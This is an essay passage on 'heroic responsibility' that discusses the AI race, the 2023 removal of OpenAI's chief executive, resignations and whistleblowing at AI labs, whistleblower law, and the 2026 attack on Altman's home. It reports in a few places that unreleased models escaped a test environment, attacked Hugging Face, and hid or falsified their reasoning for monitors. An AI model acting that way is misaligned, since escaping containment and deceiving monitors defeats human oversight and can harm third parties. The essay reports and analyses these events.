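Both kinds of harm are also hard to see from within a community. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people take up heroic responsibility. A hundred of them each do one unit of extra good, and one does 200 units of harm. The overall effect is bad, but someone who knows 50 of the 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of never meeting the person who did the harm, and will probably think the ideal works well. Effective altruists were in roughly that position in June 2022, when Joey could still cite FTX as a success for people who ignore advice.

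Kuhanj thought the disagreement came down to how well things will go by default and how easy it is to do good without causing harm. Kuhanj was optimistic about the second because ordinary people are usually right about what is good and about which clever schemes, such as fraud or violence, are wrong. This is a sensible test, and Bankman-Fried would have failed it, but it helps less with acts that ordinary people disagree about. For example, founding a company to build a dangerous technology more safely than its rivals would is legal, and many thoughtful people have admired it, while others consider it the worst thing anyone in these communities has done.

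## Founding AI companies and the removal of OpenAI's chief executive

In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, Wei Dai argued that heroic responsibility is partly to blame for a race between several companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He said the companies' leaders all think, or at least say, that they are trying to save the world, and that together they are forcing the technology on everyone else without consent. He added that the cause might be "something equivalent" to heroic responsibility that people had arrived at without reading Yudkowsky.

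That addition makes the charge more plausible but less useful, because if founders would have adopted the same attitude anyway, discouraging people from repeating Harry's speech won't slow the race much.

### Responsibility or ambition

One participant replied that most very powerful people are not taking responsibility for the world. In this participant's view, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic want global influence, which is different from taking responsibility, and for Altman especially the desire for power came first. The participant thought responsibility had been closer to the main motive for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company. These are impressions of character formed from a distance and would be hard to confirm.

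The same participant made a better argument about control. The head of a large AI company who comes to believe that it is bad for the world can't simply turn it off. They can spend years dismantling or redirecting it, or resign and be replaced. A founder is therefore creating something they probably won't be able to stop, which is irresponsible by default even if their own judgement stays intact.

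Another participant thought Yudkowsky's side constraints forbid this sort of conduct, so a founder who cited heroic responsibility would have misunderstood it. Joining a doomed race and then squabbling over control of the company seemed to this participant the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant. That may be right about Yudkowsky's intentions, but Wei Dai was talking about the idea's effects, which would include a company founded on a misunderstanding of it.

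### What the founders have said

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its original nonprofit purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The evidence included private messages about why the founders had started OpenAI and what they wanted from it.

Altman testified that he and his co-founders started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms humans across a wide range of tasks. Altman had told Musk much the same in a 2023 email, writing that OpenAI had kept Google and everyone else off the path to "unilateral control" of AGI. Musk replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake", and Altman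 agreed.

At the trial, Musk and Altman each accused the other of wanting control or money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Altman said Musk had wanted a controlling stake and had suggested that control might pass to his children when he died.

Brockman's diary is better evidence than any of this because he wasn't writing it for a court or an investor. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes an entry in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Brockman testified that the mission was his primary motive and that reaching a billion was secondary. By the time of the trial he held about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He seems to have had both motives, so both sides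 of the LessWrong argument could quote him.

Anthropic, founded by seven former leaders of OpenAI, explains itself in terms close to Wei Dai's description. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and that it is building the technology anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI more cautiously.

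Even sincere founders can make the race worse by reasoning like this. Suppose each new company adds 3 percentage points to the risk of a disaster by making the others hurry, while having a careful company in the lead would lower the risk by 10 points. Founding a company is then worthwhile for anyone with more than a 30 per cent chance of leading. If five careful founders each put their chance at 40 per cent, all five will go ahead. Together they add 15 points, but only one can lead and lower the risk by 10, so the risk ends up 5 points higher than if none had started. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is realistic. The founders' estimates add up to 200 per cent, so they can't all be right, and the people most likely to start a company are those who overestimate their chances.

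Anthropic's strategy also works only if a careful company behaves differently from its rivals when caution would put it at a disadvantage. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It could reply that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful company. But that is also the argument for entering the race, and a company that accepts it at every stage will always have a reason not to stop.

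### The case against Altman

As a check on whoever ran OpenAI, its founders had given control of the company to a nonprofit board. The board owed its duty to the mission, so it could dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusted. In November 2023 it had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

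Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. After several directors left, Sutskever took his concerns to Toner and the other independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he said at the trial that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time".

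Murati had first complained to Altman directly. In September 2022 she wrote in a document, apparently shared with him, that constant panic was producing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns directly to her. At the trial she still stood by these criticisms but called them "completely management related", according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). She also testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

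Toner attributed the removal to a pattern of behavior concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single cause. McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the removal, several of which involved safety reviews. The directors had learned of some of the matters they complained about firsthand and of others through Murati.

| Complaint about Altman | How the directors knew |
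|---|---|
| He released ChatGPT without telling the board | They found out from social media |
| He didn't disclose that he owned OpenAI's startup fund | D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and asked Altman and the board |
| He falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board | McCauley knew what she had said |
| He falsely claimed that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed no safety review | Screenshots from Murati |
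| He set executives against each other | Largely Murati's accounts, passed on by Sutskever |

If the four directors had relied only on the memo, their votes would have amounted to little more than one independent judgment, because so much of the memo came from one person. Sutskever never spoke to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and didn't know whether the model had gone through a review. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the first three complaints didn't depend on him or Murati, and they were serious enough to act on for a board whose job was to supervise the chief executive.

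The directors also had something personal at stake. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board, at a time when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported asking her to leave. Altman and Brockman had also proposed removing D'Angelo that April. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had begun to supervise the company more actively. Directors who expect to lose their seats have a selfish reason to act first, but also a legitimate one, since they can't supervise the company after they leave.

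### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed the decision to remove Altman, and they told him on a video call the next day. They named Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors didn't prepare the staff for the news. It startled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, even though his company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He immediately began working to bring Altman back.

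The directors said publicly that they had removed Altman because he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board". On Sunday they added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave no examples in either statement, so employees who had worked with Altman for years had to decide whether to side with him without being able to assess the accusation.

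Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way, but more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, where Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Murati's name came first. She had told the directors that she didn't want to be interim chief executive unless they could make the decision seem legitimate. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize ...". Toner thought Murati could have made the decision seem legitimate herself by telling her team how much she had contributed to it.

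By Monday morning Sutskever had signed the letter too. He said he had changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed". According to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, Murati gave a similar reason, saying she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. On Tuesday Altman returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

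The letter showed that the staff wanted Altman back, but not that they had considered and rejected the complaints against him, because hardly any of them knew what the complaints were. Many also had a great deal of money in the company. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them all, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his. Employees with shares may have been sincere about the mission, but the money may also have made it easier for them to believe that the mission required Altman.

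The directors and the executives disagreed about what the mission required. The executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and she stood by this afterwards. Her logic is sound. If an organisation exists to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, there must be some circumstances in which it would do more good by closing. Sutskever said he could imagine such circumstances, but that OpenAI was not in them. Toner's answer was unlikely to persuade people who were about to lose their jobs, though, especially when the directors had not explained what Altman had done.

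### Altman's account and the verdict

Altman denies that the board removed him for lying. The Mendocino Voice reported that he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When asked at the trial whether he always told the truth, he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the removal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers agreed that the removal had resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting without conducting a full inquiry, hearing Altman's response or warning the people most affected.

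Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review. McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had proposed him for the board before the removal and had known him for a long time. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. Sutskever agrees with the lawyers at least about the procedure, which he said was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced.

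The trial didn't settle who was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. If the jury had found the suit timely, it would have considered whether OpenAI's founders misused his donations and broke their promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Nobody asked the jurors to rule on whether the directors had been right to remove Altman. The testimony against Altman is still evidence, since four people who had worked closely with him gave it under oath. But Musk's lawyers chose much of what the jury heard, and they were trying to discredit Altman.

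### The role of effective altruism

Many people at the time blamed effective altruism for the removal. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI for the world, Fortune reported in December 2023. On this view, Toner and her allies removed a successful chief executive because they wanted AI to develop more slowly.

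Some evidence supports this. Toner had ties to effective altruism and had worked with Open Philanthropy. Before the removal, the board had considered adding an AI safety expert, and the candidates included Paul Christiano, whose rule about integrity is well known among effective altruists. Altman generally preferred people from commercial startups, and the board was deadlocked. Sutskever testified that during the weekend the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Toner disputes his account of those brief talks.

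Most of the evidence suggests otherwise. The complaints that led to the removal came from Sutskever and Murati, who had worked on OpenAI's technology for years and weren't known as effective altruists. D'Angelo, who ran a technology company, also signed. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the decision concerned the directors' ability to supervise the company and that they "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". WilmerHale, working for a board that had no reason to flatter her, reached much the same conclusion. *OpenAI*, thezvi's post about Sutskever's deposition, argues that Altman's side scapegoated effective altruism, which drew attention away from Altman's conduct.

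Honesty and safety were hard to separate because several of the alleged falsehoods were about safety reviews. A director who worried about catastrophic risks would take those more seriously than one who thought OpenAI was an ordinary software company. Effective altruism may have influenced Toner in that way, and may also have made her readier to accept the company's collapse. That is a much smaller role than Khosla gave it. OpenAI's directors responded to reports that Altman was dishonest by asking for evidence and acting on it, which compares well with the failure of the movement's leaders to pursue similar warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried.

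### A right to decide without the power to enforce it

The removal is a poor example of the unilateralist's curse because no single director could have dismissed Altman. Four of the six directors agreed to remove him, and choosing and judging the chief executive was the board's job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. Bostrom and colleagues recommend leaving disputed decisions to an institution with the authority to make them, and the board had that authority.

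However, the board could have gathered more information, and it had much less support than it needed. Consulting widely would have been risky. If the directors had asked twenty employees about Altman, one would probably have told him, and they had reason to think he would try to stop them. But some precautions would have been easy. Sutskever suggested witnesses in his memo for the directors to interview, and he recalled no discussion of following this up. The directors could have prepared a list of specific incidents to release with the announcement. They could also have asked Murati, before they signed anything, whether she would defend the decision in front of her staff, and used her answer to judge whether it was likely to last a week.

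In thezvi's view, the removal would have worked if the directors had given their reasons from the start and otherwise handled it well. This is plausible but untestable, since employees might have read the list of incidents and still preferred Altman and their shares. The failure set back the directors' own aims. They lost their seats, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that their replacements lacked the same experience with safety.

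Murati's part resembles Hermione's plan to tell Professor McGonagall. Murati gave the people in charge her evidence but didn't help them when they acted on it. By the standard of role responsibility she had done enough, perhaps more than enough, since executives rarely report their own chief executive to the board. Harry would have said her job wasn't finished. She might have answered that she did take responsibility for the outcome, because by Sunday she most feared the end of the company.

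Wei Dai cited the episode as an example of the dangers of heroic responsibility, arguing that it seems to justify, or even require, fighting a board that Altman thinks is obstructing his mission. Another participant replied that founders normally resist when a board tries to remove them, and don't need a special ideal to do so. Altman's messages fit this explanation. He asked Murati what the directors wanted, and offered to "just walk away if that helps". McCauley said the board had received reports that he and Brockman also rang employees and told them there had been "an evil coup". He hardly needed to defy the directors himself, because the staff could legally resign and Microsoft could legally hire them. A norm of respecting boards would have protected OpenAI's only if hundreds of employees had followed it against their own financial interests.

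## Resigning, staying and warning the public

The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 wanted Sam Altman back as chief executive. Other employees of AI companies have left or spoken up because they thought their employer was endangering the public. These employees had less power than the directors who removed Altman, and they had to decide how much to give up and how much to reveal.

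### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance. By 2024 he believed there was a 70 per cent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He told *The New York Times* that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

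OpenAI asked departing staff to sign exit papers promising never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused to sign.

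He then disclosed, among other things, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and later confirmed it. Outsiders learned from the disclosure that a safety procedure had failed, and nobody could use the information to build anything dangerous.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. They asked the companies to tolerate open criticism, drop agreements that forbid it, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.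 Their most contentious request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once the anonymous route existed, staff should try it first. This resembles the plan to inform, monitor and escalate, with publication as the last step. But the employee would still decide when the other routes had failed, and someone convinced of a danger may decide quickly that they have.

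### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the early stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed they must reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives for existing.

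In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon told Mills (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said that executives and senior researchers who chose sensible-sounding words for the press were afraid in private. Mills does not say whether Coxon had first taken his worries to Anthropic's leaders. Coxon had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to advertise the company's technology, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

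Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and fear that less responsible competitors will win. Hubinger and Marks both stayed. Marks said he did so because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely.

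Joe Benton, another safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". He had left Anthropic about two weeks earlier, though some reports described him as a current employee. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he says he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the risks of AI systems. He thinks slowing AI down is technically feasible but lacks political support, which is unlikely to come while only the companies can see what their best models do. He also thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He therefore wants companies to report near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving and submit to outside assessment.

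These people agreed about the danger but had different jobs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so by leaving he stopped contributing to what he feared. Hubinger's resignation would have left one fewer person working on a solution. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asked whether Coxon could have done more good by raising his concerns from within. He might have moved to a safety team, but it is hard to see how continuing to train stronger models would have helped.

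By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. When Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning, it drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that the public was more receptive to Coxon because it had turned against data centres earlier in 2026. He also notes that beliefs can spread simply because people see others repeating them, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

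His colleagues' agreement is better evidence, at least of what insiders believe. It is weaker evidence of the true chance of extinction, because close colleagues' estimates are seldom independent, and Hubinger had managed Benton.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days. He told CBS News that the pace of progress was a warning sign "that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). According to paddo, he then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

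It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. In July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's posts, but Senator Bernie Sanders had started working on a bill to pause AI before the posts. Anthropic went public in November.

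Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. Coxon did mention a ban, which partly addresses her complaint, but he also said he was leaving the industry altogether. By Harry's standard, he had warned people and left the rest of the work to others. Benton took a job that would let him keep checking on the companies, which is closer to heroic responsibility, though far fewer people noticed.

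### Models that employees think nobody should release

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

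Unlike Coxon, these sources spoke anonymously. That protected those who still worked at the companies, but it makes their claims harder to weigh. Readers can't tell how many sources had seen the tests and how many had heard about them from the same colleague. The OpenAI board had a similar problem in 2023, when much of its evidence came from Murati. Still, the sources described a danger and a disagreement without revealing how to build or misuse the models.

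Staff also disagreed about whether the companies should keep future models internal. Anthropic told Mills that doing so would not make a model safe. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supports that claim, because unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack during testing. Keeping models internal would also worsen Benton's problem, since the public would know even less about the most powerful systems. An employee who persuades managers to cancel a release has therefore dealt with only part of the danger.

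OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. Neither company committed to a particular limit in these statements.

### The case for working at an AI company

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, explained his decision to join Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, for almost seven years and spent much of that time studying whether advanced AI might escape human control. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is substantial and supports restraint in developing more capable AI. But he concluded, while saying he was uncertain, that helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do.

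The argument depends on what happens if people like him stay away. If Anthropic will train Claude anyway, somebody will decide its character, and a careful person may do this better than the next candidate. Even a small improvement could matter a great deal. A researcher who lowers the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today, and few other jobs offer a chance to do comparable good.

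Money could bias this judgement. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. One reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might have to conclude that training a model further or releasing it was unsafe. His plan makes leaving affordable, but it does less to help him notice when he should leave. Friends at the company and pride in the work can also affect a person's judgement, even if that person holds no shares.

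The strongest objection is that almost any employee, whatever the company does, can argue that the work will go on without them and that their replacement would care less. A company could then consist entirely of people who wish it would stop. This is uncomfortably close to Marks's statement that many staff "desperately want to slow down". The employees' argument is also the founders' argument for entering the race, applied to a single job.

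A side constraint would break the pattern. Someone could refuse to help build anything they believe has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, however useful their own part in it might be, because the people at risk have not agreed to it. If every employee who held that belief refused, the companies would at least lose many of their senior researchers. But if only the most conscientious refuse, the work continues with fewer people trying to make it safe.

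That reply is fairly good for a safety researcher whose results other developers can use, but weak for someone who makes models more capable or someone whose main effect is to reassure regulators and attract recruits. If the researcher who lowers the risk by one hundredth of a point also raises it by two hundredths by helping the company grow faster, the world would be better off if she left. She can't measure either effect, but before she starts she can write down what would make her resign and give the list to a friend outside the company who will ask her about it.

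Employees can also decide together. OpenAI's staff reversed a board's decision within five days by threatening to leave together. The July 2026 letter had more signatures than theirs, but it was a request to the government. A joint promise to stop work unless the company met certain safety conditions would put much more pressure on executives, and no signatory would have to give up a salary alone. It would also need many people to agree, so one person with a mistaken estimate couldn't carry it out.

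### Resigning, warning and publishing secrets

Neither resigning nor warning the public in general terms gives anyone a dangerous ability. Resigning is mostly a decision about one's own work. The company can hire a replacement, and the person can often return to the field. A general warning affects more people and can frighten them needlessly, but others can answer it, as Coxon's colleagues could have done if they had thought he was wrong.

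Publishing a technical secret creates a unilateralist situation among the people with access, because any one of them can release it and nobody can take it back. The secret might be a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or a reliable way round its safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people know a secret that would do harm if published, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that it comes out is 63 per cent. If each instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly resigning, the company would lose one employee on average.

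An employee can often show that a company skipped a safety test without publishing the test or the model. Daniel Ellsberg similarly held back the volumes of the Pentagon Papers on peace negotiations. Withholding dangerous material is harder when it is also the evidence, as with a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon. A journalist would have to show the transcript to experts to check it, and any of them could pass it on. In such cases the employee needs someone who can examine the evidence in confidence and has the authority to act on it.

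### Whistleblower laws

California has provided such a channel since 1 January 2026, when its law on frontier AI, SB 53, came into force. The law forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for taking evidence to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers dangerous activity even if it is legal, which addresses the main complaint in the right-to-warn letter. Companies also may not use contracts to prevent these reports.

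Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send whoever made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. An employee can therefore follow the investigation without confronting a manager. Several people who each hold part of the evidence can also report to the attorney general without knowing about one another, and the attorney general can then compare what they know.

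SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Hubinger would probably qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 does not protect posts on X or conversations with reporters, and it does not give the attorney general the power to block a model's release.

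The European Union's rules go further in one respect. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. They may go public if the authorities fail to take appropriate action, usually within three months. They may do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. Because a company may release a model in ten days, protection for a public warning before release will often depend on what counts as imminent.

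All these laws work best for an employee with evidence of a particular fault. Coxon had seen no such fault at Anthropic. He objected to any private company racing to build superintelligence, which is legal and which both companies do openly. An attorney general can investigate a concealed safety failure, but legislators would have to decide whether anyone should be building these systems, and an insider who wants to influence that decision still has to persuade the public.

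## Violence, illegal protest and the communities' response

Most people who fear that AI will kill everyone don't work at an AI company, so they can't resign in protest or disclose company secrets. They can campaign, and a few have broken the law while doing so. In April 2026 prosecutors accused a young man of trying to kill the head of OpenAI.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3.30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who had travelled to the city to kill Altman. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told the guards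 he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document.

The first part of the document was titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say that in it Moreno-Gama called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and admitted trying to kill Altman. He also wrote about "our impending extinction". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes his alleged reason for acting himself: if he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere".

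He faces two federal charges and eleven state ones. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that he brought a knife, a gun and a list of targets from Texas. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder on 5 May, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that the judge granted a request from his lawyer, Diamond Ward, for a mental health evaluation. Ward had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, answered that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

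ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered a hearing on 8 July. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported in June that police wanted to identify a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to request a late checkout two days before the attack.

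Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI, had interviewed Moreno-Gama in January. He said the arguments of Yudkowsky and other AI safety advocates had drawn him in, and that their opponents seldom had good answers. Longview's reporters had found him on a public forum run by the protest group Stop AI, and he had told them in a private message that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurance company. He was more guarded in the interview. When asked whether somebody should kill Altman, he said no, because "one person is not really gonna do that much of a dent".

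Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people near Altman's home and booked them for negligently firing a gun. A local newspaper reported this as a second attack on Altman. OpenAI's spokesperson said the incident was unrelated and there was no sign that anyone had targeted the house. It is therefore not evidence about people who fear AI.

Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. He wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. The groups that had warned most loudly about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day.

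### The argument that belief in doom implies violence

Some critics did not believe these condemnations, or thought that the people making them had no right to. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who warn about AI believe that it will probably kill everyone.
2. If that is true, stopping it justifies almost anything, including violence.
3. So people who believe it should support violence against those building AI.
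4. Nearly all of them condemn such violence.
5. So either they don't believe their own warnings or they are inconsistent.

*Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects examples. One critic wrote that people who held these beliefs but refused to be violent were cowards. Another asked an activist why she didn't bomb a data centre. Other critics accepted the third step but concluded that people should stop saying AI might end humanity, because somebody will act on it. Critics can therefore dismiss advocates as dangerous if they support violence and as not worth taking seriously if they oppose it.

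Moreno-Gama's alleged reason for acting seems to share an assumption with the taunts, that a person proves a belief by being violent for it. Yudkowsky rejects this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he posted three days after the attack. He points out that in 1945 many people feared that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. Those people spent years building an international system to limit the spread of the weapons, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were.

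The second step of the critics' argument is the weak one, and there are two ways to deny it. Mowshowitz denies it on moral grounds, saying that violence would be wrong even if it worked. Anyone who accepts a side constraint against killing can say the same without doubting that the danger is real. Some critics complained that advocates talked mostly about violence being ineffective, as though they would otherwise favour it. Mowshowitz answered that people dwell on ineffectiveness because it is less obvious, whereas almost everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral.

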